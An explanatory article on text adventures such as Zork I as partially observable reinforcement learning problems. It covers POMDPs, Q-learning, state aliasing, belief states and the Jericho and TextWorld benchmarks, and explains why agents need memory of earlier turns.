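# Text-based games as partially observable reinforcement learning problems: why agents need memory and history

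## Text adventures as a decision problem

A text adventure, also called interactive fiction, is a computer game played entirely through text. The program prints a description of a place, waits for the player to type a short command such as "go north" or "open mailbox", and prints the result. Zork, one of the most famous examples, began on a mainframe computer. It was too large for early home machines, so the company Infocom split it into three games, as Microsoft (2025) recounted when releasing their source code under an open licence. All three run on the Z-Machine, a specification for a virtual computer that software on any real computer can imitate.

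Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act. Researchers in the field took up text adventures partly for the language and partly because each game stores a whole world but shows the player only a few lines of it at a time. An agent that reacts only to the current lines sometimes cannot tell which command is right, because the information it needs appeared many turns earlier. The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Much of the research on text-game agents concerns what an agent should keep from earlier turns and in what form.

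### A few turns of Zork I

Zork I opens in a field west of a white house with a boarded front door and a small mailbox. Typing "open mailbox" reveals a leaflet, and typing "take leaflet" brings the reply "Taken." *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) includes a longer transcript of play by an agent trained for the study. From the mailbox, the agent walks round the house to a window, opens it and climbs into the kitchen, which earns 10 points. In the living room it pushes a rug aside, finds a trap door, opens it, picks up a sword and a brass lantern, and goes down, which earns another 25. The trap door crashes shut and someone above bars it. The game then prints "It is pitch black. You are likely to be eaten by a grue," and the agent responds with "turn on lantern".

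In this scene, the observation is the text the agent receives at one step, and the action is the command it types. The reward is the change in the game's score, which is zero for most commands. An episode is one play of the game, from the opening field until the game ends or the agent reaches a step limit the researcher sets.

The hidden state is everything the program stores at a given moment. Some of it appears in the text, such as the window standing open, but much of it does not. A listing of Zork I's internal variables at the IF Archive, an online collection of interactive fiction, includes a count of matches and separate flags for whether the thief is present, the grate is unlocked and the player has moved the leaves. According to Jericho's *Frotz Environment* reference page, a complete saved game holds the program's working memory, its stack, a few pointers and the current position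 of the random-number generator.

### From a Markov decision process to a POMDP

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a Markov decision process as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The agent sees the current state at every step. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier states, a condition called the Markov property.

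A game program satisfies the Markov property almost by construction. It processes each command using only the command and the contents of its memory, so two plays that reach identical memory contents will unfold identically if the same commands follow. The printed text does not have this property. The game prints "Taken." whether the player picks up a leaflet or a painting, but what can happen next differs.

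A POMDP keeps the four parts of an MDP but hides the state from the agent. The agent receives an observation instead, so the definition adds a set of possible observations Ω and a function O that gives the probability of each one. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár et al., 2018) applies this model to text games and includes the discount factor γ, giving the seven-part tuple (S, A, T, O, Ω, R, γ).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Zork I excerpt |
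|---|---|---|
| S | The set of hidden states | Every possible content of the program's memory; in one of them the window is open and the leaflet is in the player's hand |
| A | The set of actions | Commands such as "open mailbox" or "down" |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | "Down" in the living room puts the player in the cellar and bars the trap door |
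| Ω | The set of observations | Every text the program can print, "Taken." among them |
| O(s′, a, o) | The probability of reading text o after action a has led to state s′ | In the unlit cellar, the warning about the grue |
| R(s, a) | The reward for action a in state s | 10 points for climbing into the kitchen, 25 for going down |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | Nothing in the game; the researcher picks it |

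Notation varies between papers. Hausknecht and colleagues, for instance, write O for the set of observations and leave the observation function out.

They describe the transitions of these games as mostly deterministic and name Zork I as an exception. A thief wanders through it at random, and the number of blows it takes to kill a monster varies. Whether this counts as chance depends on what the state includes. The saved game includes the random-number generator, so restoring a save and repeating the same swing at the troll should give the same result. The fight is therefore deterministic if S includes the generator, and it looks random only because the player cannot see the generator. Without the generator in S, T has to assign probabilities to the fight's outcomes.

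The discount factor γ sets how much a later reward counts now. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, 10 points three steps away are worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. In the walkthrough that Hausknecht and colleagues used to grade Zork I, rewards come about nine steps apart, and 10 points nine steps away are worth a little under 4.

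### Policies, Q-values and learning from error

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a Markov decision process it can be a lookup from state to action, and Kaelbling and colleagues recount the proof that some policy of this kind is optimal. In a POMDP the agent never sees the state, so it can't use such a lookup. They argue that acting well takes memory of earlier actions and observations, because an agent that looks up only its latest observation, an approach they call naive, does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Their method condenses that history into a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states.

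They also point out that the model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Typing "inventory" in Zork I moves nothing, but it can be the best command for a player who has lost track of the lantern.

Most of the early agents for text games choose by Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards:

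Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent does not know these numbers at the start. It guesses, acts, and corrects the guess by comparing it with a slightly better-informed one made a step later. This is temporal-difference learning, and in its Q-learning form, as He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, give it, the correction is

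Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and η is the learning rate, a small number that limits how much any single experience changes the estimate. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, which is the new estimate of the action's value minus the old one.

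Suppose every estimate is still zero, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The agent types "down" in the living room and receives 25 points. The error is 25 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 25, so the estimate for "down" rises to 2.5. In a later episode, the agent types "take all" just before going down. That command earns no points, but it leads to a position with an action whose estimate is 2.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 − 0 = 2.25, so the estimate for "take all" rises to 0.225. Over many episodes, the value of the 25 points spreads back to earlier commands, first those involving the trap door, then the rug and eventually the window outside.

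The play-through from Hausknecht and colleagues shows the end of that process, with the trained agent's Q-values printed beside its commands. The last column uses a discount factor of 0.9, which closely reproduces their numbers.

| Command | Q-value | Points received | Best Q-value one step later | Points + 0.9 × next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open window | 25.55 | 0 | 28.65 | 25.79 |
| west, into the kitchen | 28.65 | 10 | 21.32 | 29.19 |
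| open the trap door | 26.00 | 0 | 28.88 | 25.99 |
| take all | 28.88 | 0 | 31.94 | 28.75 |
| down | 31.94 | 25 | 7.35 | 31.62 |

The second and last columns nearly agree, so there is little left to correct along this route. For "down", the error is about −0.3, so an update with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the estimate by about 0.03. The fall from 31.94 to 7.35 is not a mistake, because the agent already has the 25 points by then and expects little from the dark.

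A table with one entry for each state and action would be far too large for Zork I, so agents use a neural network to compute the Q-value and adjust its weights to reduce the error. The network also has to work from text, so in practice Q(s, a) becomes Q(o, a), where the observation o stands in for the state s. This substitution is harmless only if the text identifies the state well enough to choose a good command. When two states that need different commands produce the same text (state aliasing), the network computes the same Q-values for both.

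### TextWorld and Jericho

Much of this research uses two platforms. One of them, TextWorld, which Microsoft Research and academic colleagues introduced in 2018, generates its own games. Its engine lays out rooms, fills them with objects and obstacles, and creates a quest together with its solution, and a grammar turns the underlying state into sentences. The researcher sets the number of rooms and objects, the length of the quest, and how much information is hidden. Côté and colleagues describe adding a list of the game's objects, or even the entire state, to each observation so that an experimenter can remove partial observability and leave the other difficulties in place.

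Such control makes the games less realistic. Human players often find the solution to a TextWorld game very easy or even obvious, according to *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022), whereas the games in Jericho were written to challenge and entertain people. Jericho, released in 2019, gives those human-written games a standard interface. The agent sends a string, and the interface returns the game's text, the reward and a signal for whether the game is over. In the conference version of their paper, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2020) counted fifty-six supported games, meaning games in which Jericho can read the score and detect changes in the game world. These include Infocom titles such as Zork and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and the horror game *Anchorhead*. The walkthrough for Zork I, a written sequence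 of commands that completes the game, is about 400 steps long.

The first difficulty for an agent in these games, before memory, is finding commands that work. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 700⁴, or about 240 billion, four-word strings, and the game's parser rejects nearly all of them. Jericho reduces this number with templates, command patterns such as "put _ in _" that its developers obtained by decompiling each game. A typical game has about 200 templates with at most two blanks, which gives 200 × 700², or 98 million, possible actions. Zork I, with 237 templates and 697 words, has about 115 million. (Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* gives 98 million for Zork I, apparently confusing it with the typical game.) At any given moment, very few of these actions are valid, meaning that the game accepts them and they change its hidden state. Microsoft's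 *Jericho Quick-start* lists four at the opening of Zork I: south, west, north and "open mailbox".

Jericho can therefore give the agent help that a human player would not get. Hausknecht and colleagues call these aids handicaps and ask researchers to report which ones they use. They list five:

1. A fixed random seed, which makes a game with chance events replay identically.
2. Saving and loading, so that an agent can try a command and take it back.
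3. The game's own templates and vocabulary.
4. The object tree, the program's internal record of what is where. The player is an object in the tree, attached to the current room, and whatever the player carries hangs beneath the player.
5. Detection of changes in the game world, which identifies the valid actions.

To detect the valid actions, Jericho saves the game and fills every template with every combination of the objects present. It executes each resulting command, checks whether the object tree has changed, and restores the save. This method misses the rare command that changes only a variable outside the tree. It also excludes, by definition, every command that only gives information. For example, once the agent in the play-through holds the leaflet, its list of valid actions includes putting the leaflet down and putting it back in the mailbox, but not reading it.

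Several of these aids expose part of the hidden state, and experiments are needed to measure how much that affects an agent's score. The 2020 version of the paper groups the handicaps differently. It also counts the room description, the inventory and the score as handicaps when an agent receives them as extra input.

### The DRRN agent and the scores of 2019

The agent in the play-through is a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, or DRRN. Ji He and colleagues designed it for choice-based games, in which the player picks from a short menu. One network turns the text on the screen into a vector, another does the same for each option, and the DRRN computes the option's Q-value from the two vectors. This lets the number of options change from turn to turn. In the game *Saving John*, their best version averaged a final reward of 18.7, against 9.0 for the best of the other Q-networks they tried.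 They represented each text as a bag of words, which ignores word order, and treated the text on the screen as the state itself.

Hausknecht and colleagues rebuilt the design for Jericho with gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU processes a text piece by piece and updates a vector as it goes, so word order counts. Three separate GRUs process the game's reply to the last command, the inventory, and the description of the current room. The agent gets the inventory and room description by issuing "inventory" and "look" and then restoring the saved game, so these commands use no turns. The network joins the three resulting vectors into one and appends a vector for a valid action, which another GRU encodes. Two further layers turn the result into a single number, Q(o, a). The network calculates this number for every valid action, and the agent then picks an action at random, with probabilities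 that strongly favour higher Q-values.

DRRN keeps no earlier observations. Its GRUs are recurrent only along the words of a single text, and they start afresh at the next step. Its "replay memory" stores past transitions for training, and the agent does not consult it when choosing a command. DRRN does receive the inventory text at each step, which shows that it holds the lantern, so it need not remember picking the lantern up. But the game reports some facts only once. It mentions the barring of the trap door when it happens, and the description of the cellar that appears when the lantern comes on does not mention the door. From that step on, nothing in DRRN's input shows that the way back is shut.

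Even so, *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) still presents DRRN as a prominent method for text games and attributes its popularity to its ability to handle large and changing sets of actions.

In 2019 Hausknecht and colleagues compared it with three other agents on thirty-two games. One picked at random from a dozen or so common commands. NAIL played each game once, with no training on it and no handicaps, using hand-written rules to build a map and a language model to decide how to handle objects. TDQN, short for Template-DQN, learned as DRRN did but had to assemble its commands from templates and vocabulary. The authors divided each score by the game's maximum and averaged over the games:

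| Agent | Average normalized score, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.8% |
| NAIL | 4.9% |
| TDQN | 6.1% |
| DRRN | 10.7% |

(The 2020 version prints 1.7% for DRRN, a slip that its own game-by-game scores contradict.)

About half of the random agent's 1.8% average comes from one easy game, *Detective*, where an agent can collect points just by wandering around. *Adventure* starts the player with 36 points out of 350, and all four agents finished with 36. No agent scored any points in five of the games. On *Zork I*, DRRN averaged 32.6 points out of 350, roughly the value of getting into the cellar. Its training episodes stopped after 100 valid actions, a quarter of the length of the walkthrough, so it probably couldn't have reached most of the game, however much it could remember.

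The gaps between the agents' scores do not measure the value of memory either. "Interactive Fiction Games: A Colossal Adventure" attributes DRRN's lead over TDQN to the list of valid actions, which means DRRN does not have to estimate values for all the templates and words. In Zork I, both agents got stuck underground, where they faced darkness, mazes and fights, and only some of these difficulties come from forgetting. NAIL was the only agent that kept a record of where it had been, but it was also the only one that played every game without first training on it, so its score of 4.9% does not show how much the record helped.

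## Why the same text can call for different actions

Looking at single positions in a game can show where forgetting hurts an agent, which the average scores from 2019 cannot. In *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) use the Living Room of Zork I, which contains the trap door, as an example. The player may read the same observation there before and after solving the puzzle of the dark place, but "go down" is the right command in only one of these cases.

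### The Living Room and the lantern

A player who goes down into the dark cellar without the brass lantern will probably die there. On the first visit, the description of the Living Room includes the lantern, which sits on the trophy case. Once the player picks it up, the description no longer mentions it, and reads the same whether the player is still carrying the lantern or has left it in another room.

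The inventory text that DRRN receives removes part of this ambiguity because it shows whether the agent is holding the lantern. If it isn't, the agent has to fetch the lantern before going down, so it needs the lantern's location. Gu and colleagues point out that this information appeared in an earlier observation and is missing from the current one.

Suppose the agent is in the kitchen, empty-handed, and needs the lantern. A passage leads west to the Living Room, and an open window leads east to the back of the house. In one play, the lantern is still on the trophy case in the Living Room. In another, the agent carried it out through the window and dropped it on the grass. The kitchen description and the inventory are identical in both plays, but the agent should go west in the first and east in the second. A policy that uses only the current text is therefore wrong in one of the two plays,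 however long it trains. An agent that had kept the last description of each room could look up where the lantern was.

### What the text leaves out

In generated games, objects in other rooms can also make the same text call for different actions. Côté and colleagues describe a room with a locked blue chest, where the sensible next command depends on whether the agent has already seen or picked up a blue key. The text may also omit the fact that a chest is locked, or what is inside it.

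Other facts are stored as flags and counters and have no place on the map. *Learning ZIL*, a manual for the language in which Infocom wrote its games, includes the code that defines the Living Room. The room's west exit leads to a "strange passage" if a flag named CYCLOPS-FLED is set; otherwise, the game prints a message that the wooden door is nailed shut. A player in the Living Room can infer this flag because the fleeing cyclops leaves a hole in the door and the room's description changes. The number of matches left is harder to infer, since the inventory lists a matchbook whatever the count. *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (Zelinka, 2018) gives the player's health as another statistic that a game may track without printing it. Côté and colleagues mention a switch that has no visible effect when thrown but is needed to finish the game. They also cite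 a 1987 game in which a rising tide blocks the player's way, so a command that works early in the game can fail later.

In some games, separate rooms share a description. The best-known case is the maze in *Adventure*, where many rooms have the description "You are in a maze of twisty little passages, all alike." These rooms have different exits, and the program stores them under different numbers, but the player sees only that sentence.

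The fight with the troll in Zork I is ambiguous for a shorter time. Each swing of the sword produces a line about its effect, such as a miss or a wound, which is replaced on the next turn. Looking at the room again shows that a troll is there, but not how badly he has been hurt. The player needs to know this to decide whether to strike again or retreat, and some later agents retrieve it from the record of past turns.

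Rewards can also be ambiguous. Côté and colleagues note that in some games the agent earns points only the first time it examines a clue. The room and the clue may look the same afterwards, but examining the clue again earns nothing.

Zelinka also describes the reverse mismatch, in which several texts describe the same hidden state. A game may print "There is a glass on the table" on one visit and describe the same glass in different words on the next. This slows learning because the agent has to discover that the two sentences mean the same thing. It does not by itself require memory, since each sentence contains what the agent needs.

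### Marking the rooms of a maze

Players of *Adventure* learned to tell the identical rooms apart by dropping objects in them. A player who drops a sword in one room and walks north may read the same sentence again. If the new description does not list a sword, this is a different room, and the player can drop a bottle there before going south. Côté and colleagues warn that exits and entrances in these games do not always match, so going south may not lead back to the first room. The player is back in the first room if the next description lists the sword, and in a third room if it lists neither object.

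Dropping a different object in each room works because it changes the hidden state in a way that the text shows. Before the player drops anything, the rooms differ only in ways that the program doesn't display. Afterwards, each description includes a different object. For a maze of n identical rooms, n − 1 different objects are enough, because the player can recognize the last room by its lack of a marker.

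Once the markers are in place, even an agent without memory can get through the maze, using rules such as "where the sword is, go west". Placing them is harder for such an agent because each drop uses a turn, earns no points, and helps only after the agent has learned a route that uses the markers. The markers also have to be in the same rooms in every episode, or the Q-values the agent learned for "the room with the sword" will apply to the wrong room. In Zork I, the thief may also carry the markers away.

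### Identical text and merged encodings

Unlike the kitchen example, Gu and colleagues describe a failure that can occur even when the text contains the necessary fact. They take an observation from their Zork I transcript and imagine adding a lantern to the inventory. A recurrent network might encode the two texts almost identically because they differ by only one item. Yet the same command leads to death without the lantern and to exploration of the underground with it.

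The network computes its Q-values from that encoding. If two encodings are nearly equal, their Q-values will be too, unless training has made the later layers very sensitive to the small difference. Training can do this because going down produces large errors in opposite directions depending on whether the agent has the lantern. But the agent has to experience both outcomes often enough for the network to learn to use the one word that distinguishes the two cases.

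A researcher can tell these two failures apart by comparing the raw texts. If the texts match exactly, no encoder can distinguish them, and the agent needs its history or some access to the hidden state. If the texts differ, a better encoder may be enough.

One remedy for merged encodings is to stop encoding meaning. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier version of DRRN that hashes each text to an integer and uses that integer to seed a random vector. Adding the word "lantern" to a text changes the integer and so produces an unrelated vector. The two kitchens still get identical vectors because their texts are identical. Hashing also separates texts that an agent would do better to treat alike. If the only change is that a window is now open wider, the agent has to learn the value of every command from scratch.

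### How a shared estimate leads the agent astray

It might seem safe to merge two states if the same command is best in both. McCallum, in *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State* (1996), proved that it isn't, using a small maze of corridors with three T-shaped junctions. The agent starts at junction x₃, facing south, and turns right or left. Turning right takes it to x₁. Turning left takes it to x₂ by a slightly longer corridor, which costs a little more. At x₁ or x₂ it faces north and turns once more, collects a reward or a penalty, and returns to the start. El Asri and Trischler (2019), in *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, who trained recurrent networks on this maze, list the rewards:

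| Junction | Facing | Turn right | Turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ (start) | South | −0.5, leads to x₁ | −0.7, leads to x₂ |
| x₁ | North | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| x₂ | North | +1.0 | −1.3 |

At both x₁ and x₂ the best turn is right. Counting both steps without discounting, the two sensible routes earn:

- left, then right: −0.7 + 1.0 = 0.3
- right, then right: −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2

So the agent should start by going left.

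Now suppose the agent can sense only whether it is facing north or south. It can no longer tell x₁ from x₂, but it doesn't seem to need to, because it can still follow the rule "left when facing south, right when facing north" and earn 0.3.

A Q-learning agent will not find that rule. It keeps a single estimate, v, for the value of facing north, and uses it to evaluate both opening moves. It values left at −0.7 + v and right at −0.5 + v. The estimate for right is higher by 0.2 whatever v is, because the better reward at x₂ raises both estimates equally.

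More experience does not help. If the agent visits x₁ and x₂ equally often, v settles at 0.85, the average of 0.7 and 1.0, and the agent values going left at 0.15 and going right at 0.35. It then goes right nearly every time, so it mostly sees x₁, and v drifts down towards 0.7. Its estimate for going right becomes −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, which is what that route earns. The temporal-difference error on this route is now zero, so the agent keeps going right.

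Discounting does not remove the problem either. With a discount factor γ, the left route earns −0.7 + γ and the right route −0.5 + 0.7γ, so left is better whenever γ is above two-thirds. According to McCallum, the problem arises when the path to the better of the merged states has a slightly larger penalty than the other path, but the better state's extra reward still outweighs the difference. Here the extra penalty is 0.2 and the extra reward is 0.3. He did not think this combination would be unusual in practice.

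Two passages in a text adventure might lead to rooms with the same description, each containing a chest. "Open chest" is the best command in both rooms, but one chest holds more treasure and is one step further away. An agent that assigns a single value to the description will value both rooms equally, so it will take the shorter passage.

McCallum concluded that an agent must distinguish states that differ in value, as well as states that need different actions. He proposed merging two states only if they have the same value and need the same action, but he had no proof that this rule always keeps exactly the distinctions an agent needs.

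The agent could avoid the mistake in the maze without telling x₁ from x₂ if it judged its first move by the total reward for the whole episode. Once it reliably turns right at the second junction, episodes that begin with left earn 0.3 and those that begin with right earn 0.2, so it would choose left. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) notes more generally, in a footnote, that in tasks that end at a goal, averaging the payoffs of whole paths gives the correct values for a fixed policy, while temporal-difference learning from one step to the next does not.

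Whole-episode totals can mislead because they include the agent's later mistakes. If the agent still turns at random at the second junction, starting left earns −0.85 on average and starting right earns −0.65, so right looks better. Starting left earns more on average only when the agent turns right at the second junction more than five times in six. Judging whole episodes also would not help in the kitchen, where the identical texts need different commands.

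Clues that pay only once distort the estimates in another way. Singh and colleagues worked out what Q-learning converges to when it treats observations as states and explores with a fixed policy. Each Q-value becomes an average over the hidden states behind the text, weighted by how often the agent is in each of them when it takes that action. Suppose that a clue pays 10 points on the first reading and nothing afterwards, that the agent sees only the room description, and that one reading in five is a first reading. The average reward for reading the clue is then 2 points. Reading it leaves the agent facing the same description, so if reading is the highest-valued command there, its Q-value with γ = 0.9 satisfies

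Q = 2 + 0.9 × Q, which gives Q = 20.

That is twice the most reward the clue can give. If the agent acts on this estimate and rereads the clue until only 1% of its readings are first readings, the average reward falls to 0.1 and the Q-value to 1. In an ordinary Markov decision process, Q-learning reaches the same values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails when the agent cannot see the state.

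### When acting at random beats any fixed rule

An agent without memory may do better by choosing actions at random than by always choosing the same action for the same observation. Singh and colleagues give an example with two hidden states, a single observation and two actions, A and B. In one state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step.

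Without seeing the state, a fixed rule has to choose the same action every time. At best it earns R once, moves to the other state, and then loses R at every step from then on. An agent that tosses a coin breaks even on average. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are:

| How the agent chooses | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| It sees the hidden state | 10 |
| It alternates A and B, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
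| It tosses a fair coin | 0 on average |
| It always chooses the same action, starting in the right state | −8 |

The losses grow in proportion to R, so failing to tell just two states apart can cost an arbitrarily large amount.

In text games, a fixed rule can also trap the agent. Zelinka gives the example of an agent that always goes north from one room and south from the next, and so walks back and forth forever. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent following a fixed rule without memory may never reach its goal. Some randomness in its choice of actions will eventually get the agent out.

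DRRN chooses its commands with some randomness. In the two-state example, A and B would have equal Q-values by symmetry, so DRRN would choose each with equal probability. This is partly luck, because in less symmetrical situations its probabilities still follow the averaged Q-values, which need not give the best mixture of actions.

Finding the best mixture is hard in general. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems grow. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016) notes that this remains true when the policy may act at random. But it also cites earlier work in which random policies without memory came close to the best possible result in many tasks, and suggests that doing without memory may not be much of a limitation in practice.

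That optimism may not carry over to text adventures, where the agent often needs a long run of correct commands. McCallum warned that the chance of completing such a run falls steeply as the number of ambiguous states grows. In a maze of ten identical rooms with two plausible exits each, an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly every time. If a wrong choice only wastes a turn, the agent will still get through in about twenty moves. If a wrong choice is dangerous, as it is for a player standing over the trap door without a lantern, guessing may be too risky, as McCallum also warned.

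He also describes an algorithm by Steven Whitehead that avoids ambiguous states. When a state gives inconsistent rewards, the algorithm assigns it such a low value that the agent never goes there again. This works only if the world is deterministic and some route to the goal avoids all ambiguous states. In Zork I, an agent that learned to avoid the Living Room would lose its route into the cellar.

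The alternating agent in the table scores at least 8, far better than the coin, and it only has to remember its last action. The agent in the kitchen would need to look further back, to the turn when it last saw the lantern.

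## How history identifies the hidden state

The agent's history is a long list of texts and commands, and the turn on which it last saw the lantern is one entry in that list. Estimating the hidden state from such a list is an old problem in control theory. Åström described the general framework in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Kaelbling and colleagues give the rule for computing the estimate.

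### The belief update

The estimate is the belief state b, which gives every hidden state s a probability b(s). After the agent takes action a and reads text o, its new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

where the sum runs over every state s that the agent might have been in. The sum gives the probability that the action led to s′, before the agent reads anything. The factor O is the probability that the game prints o in that state, so a state in which the game would have printed something else drops to zero. The sign ∝ means that the agent then divides all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

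Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the agent can tell only whether it is on the goal. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. If the agent runs into a wall, it stays put. The agent starts on one of the other three squares, each equally likely, and tries to go east twice without reaching the goal.

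| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent can reach square 2 only from square 1, so the probability of arriving there is 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.3. The three squares that are not the goal have a total probability of 0.667, and dividing 0.3 by 0.667 gives the 0.450 for square 2. The agent observes "not the goal" at every step, yet by the end it is fairly sure that it is on square 4, because if it had been on square 2 before the second move, it would probably have reached the goal.

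The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history. Once the agent has computed it correctly, further detail about past actions or observations would add no information about the current state. Because of the Markov property, two histories that produce the same belief also have the same best next action. The agent can update the belief using only the old belief, the latest action and the latest text, so it doesn't need to keep the transcript.

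Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent has to keep track of how uncertain it is as well as which state is most probable, because a lost agent may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess.

### A key in one of four rooms

Suppose four rooms open off a hall and one of them contains a key, with an equal chance for each. The key doesn't move, and the description of its room mentions it. The agent has to return to the hall between rooms, and the hall looks the same every time.

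The agent enters the first room and finds no key. The update multiplies that room's probability by 0 and the others by 1, which leaves three rooms with 1/4 each. Dividing by their total, 3/4, raises each to 1/3. After a second empty room, the remaining two have probability 1/2 each. After a third, the last room has probability 1, so the agent knows where the key is without having seen it.

An agent that remembers the empty rooms is equally likely to find the key on its first, second, third or fourth visit, so it needs 2.5 visits on average. An agent that forgets them and picks a room at random each time has a 1 in 4 chance on every visit, so it needs 4 visits on average and has a 6% chance of still searching after ten.

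The first agent doesn't need to read much. It could follow a fixed list of the four rooms, try "take key" in each, and still average 2.5. But it would have to remember its place in the list, because the hall doesn't show which room comes next.

### Commands that only gather information

Suppose a note on a table in the hall names the room with the key. Reading it takes a turn and moves nothing. If visiting a room also takes one turn, an agent that reads the note finds the key in 2 turns, instead of 2.5 on average. With two rooms, reading the note first would still take 2 turns, but searching would average 1.5, so the note would not be worth reading. The value of information depends on how much it improves later choices.

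The value of reading the note also depends on memory. An agent without memory gains nothing from the note if the text has left the screen by the time it chooses a door. It spends one turn reading and then makes 4 visits on average, which is worse than not reading the note.

Kaelbling and colleagues analyse a problem in which, unlike in the note example, one observation isn't enough. An agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent receives 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which gives the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening is worth −45 on average. After the agent has heard the tiger once on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After it has heard the tiger there twice, the probability that the tiger is on the left is about 0.97, and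 opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7.

If the game goes on indefinitely, with the tiger placed again each time the agent opens a door, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The agent can follow this policy with a counter from −2 to 2, without keeping the transcript or the probabilities. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five, so less reliable observations require more memory. Kaelbling and colleagues note that for some problems that never end, no finite amount of memory is enough to act optimally.

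Descriptions in text adventures are mostly reliable, so one "look" usually tells the player what is in the room. A second is useful only if something may have changed since, such as when the thief has passed through. Many commands both reveal information and change the world. As Côté and colleagues observe, the player has to open a box to find out what is in it. DRRN receives the results of "look" and "inventory" without using a turn, so it never has to decide whether to use a turn on either command.

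### When the commands alone fix the state

In most text adventures, transitions are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, so the belief update is trivial for someone who knows the program. The belief starts with probability 1 on a single state, and each command moves all of that probability to a single next state. The commands typed so far therefore determine the hidden state, and the game's text gives no further information about it. Hausknecht and colleagues name *Anchorhead* and *Zork I* as exceptions, but fixing the random seed makes both deterministic.

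Kaelbling and colleagues point out that when the starting state is known and actions are deterministic, a plan can be a fixed sequence of actions that requires no feedback. A walkthrough is such a plan. A player could finish Zork I by typing in a walkthrough with the screen off, as long as the game uses the seed the walkthrough was written for.

A learning agent can find a winning sequence of commands by trial and error, without access to the program's rules. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues, 2020) does this with Go-Explore, a method first developed for Atari games. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations, each with the best command sequence known to reach it. It picks a promising entry, returns there, tries random valid commands, and adds any new situations it finds. The search found winning sequences for 4,279 of 4,440 generated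 cooking games, in which the player gathers ingredients and follows a recipe within 50 steps.

The archive identifies a situation only by the words of the room description and the score so far, so it merges many hidden states. This does little harm, because each entry also holds a command sequence, and replaying that sequence leads to exactly one state.

Agents that use the text can still play adequately without understanding it. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested this in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, with a hashed-text experiment that Gu and colleagues later built on. They trained DRRN on twelve Jericho games with fixed seeds, then replaced every observation and command with a random vector that served only as a label. They also tried cutting the observation down to the name of the current location.

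| What DRRN receives | Average normalized score, last 100 episodes | Average of the highest scores seen |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 21% | 38% |
| Random labels for texts and commands | 25% | 39% |
| Location name only, with commands as text | 12% | 35% |

The agent with random labels did worse than the ordinary one on only one game, Zork I, where it scored 35.5 points against 39.4. The location-only agent found scores nearly as high as the other agents did, but it could not reach them reliably. Its observation is the same before and after it moves the rug in the Living Room, and the list of valid commands shows some of the difference but evidently not enough.

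### Shuffled games and new games

A score on a single deterministic game is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent uses memory within an episode. The agent explores over thousands of episodes and stores what it learns in its network's weights. If the key is always in the third room, the agent learns to go straight there, and remembering empty rooms would not help it. If the key moves to a random room at the start of each episode, the weights can no longer store its location, and remembering empty rooms again shortens the search from 4 visits to 2.5 on average.

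Changing the game's random seed does not have this effect. Yao and colleagues repeated their experiment once per game with a new seed in each episode. The ordinary agent and the one with random labels both averaged about 17%, with most of the drop on *Dragon*, *Zork I* and *Zork III*. A new seed changes where the thief turns up, how a fight goes and sometimes the wording of a text, but the map and puzzles stay the same, so an agent can still memorize which commands usually earn points.

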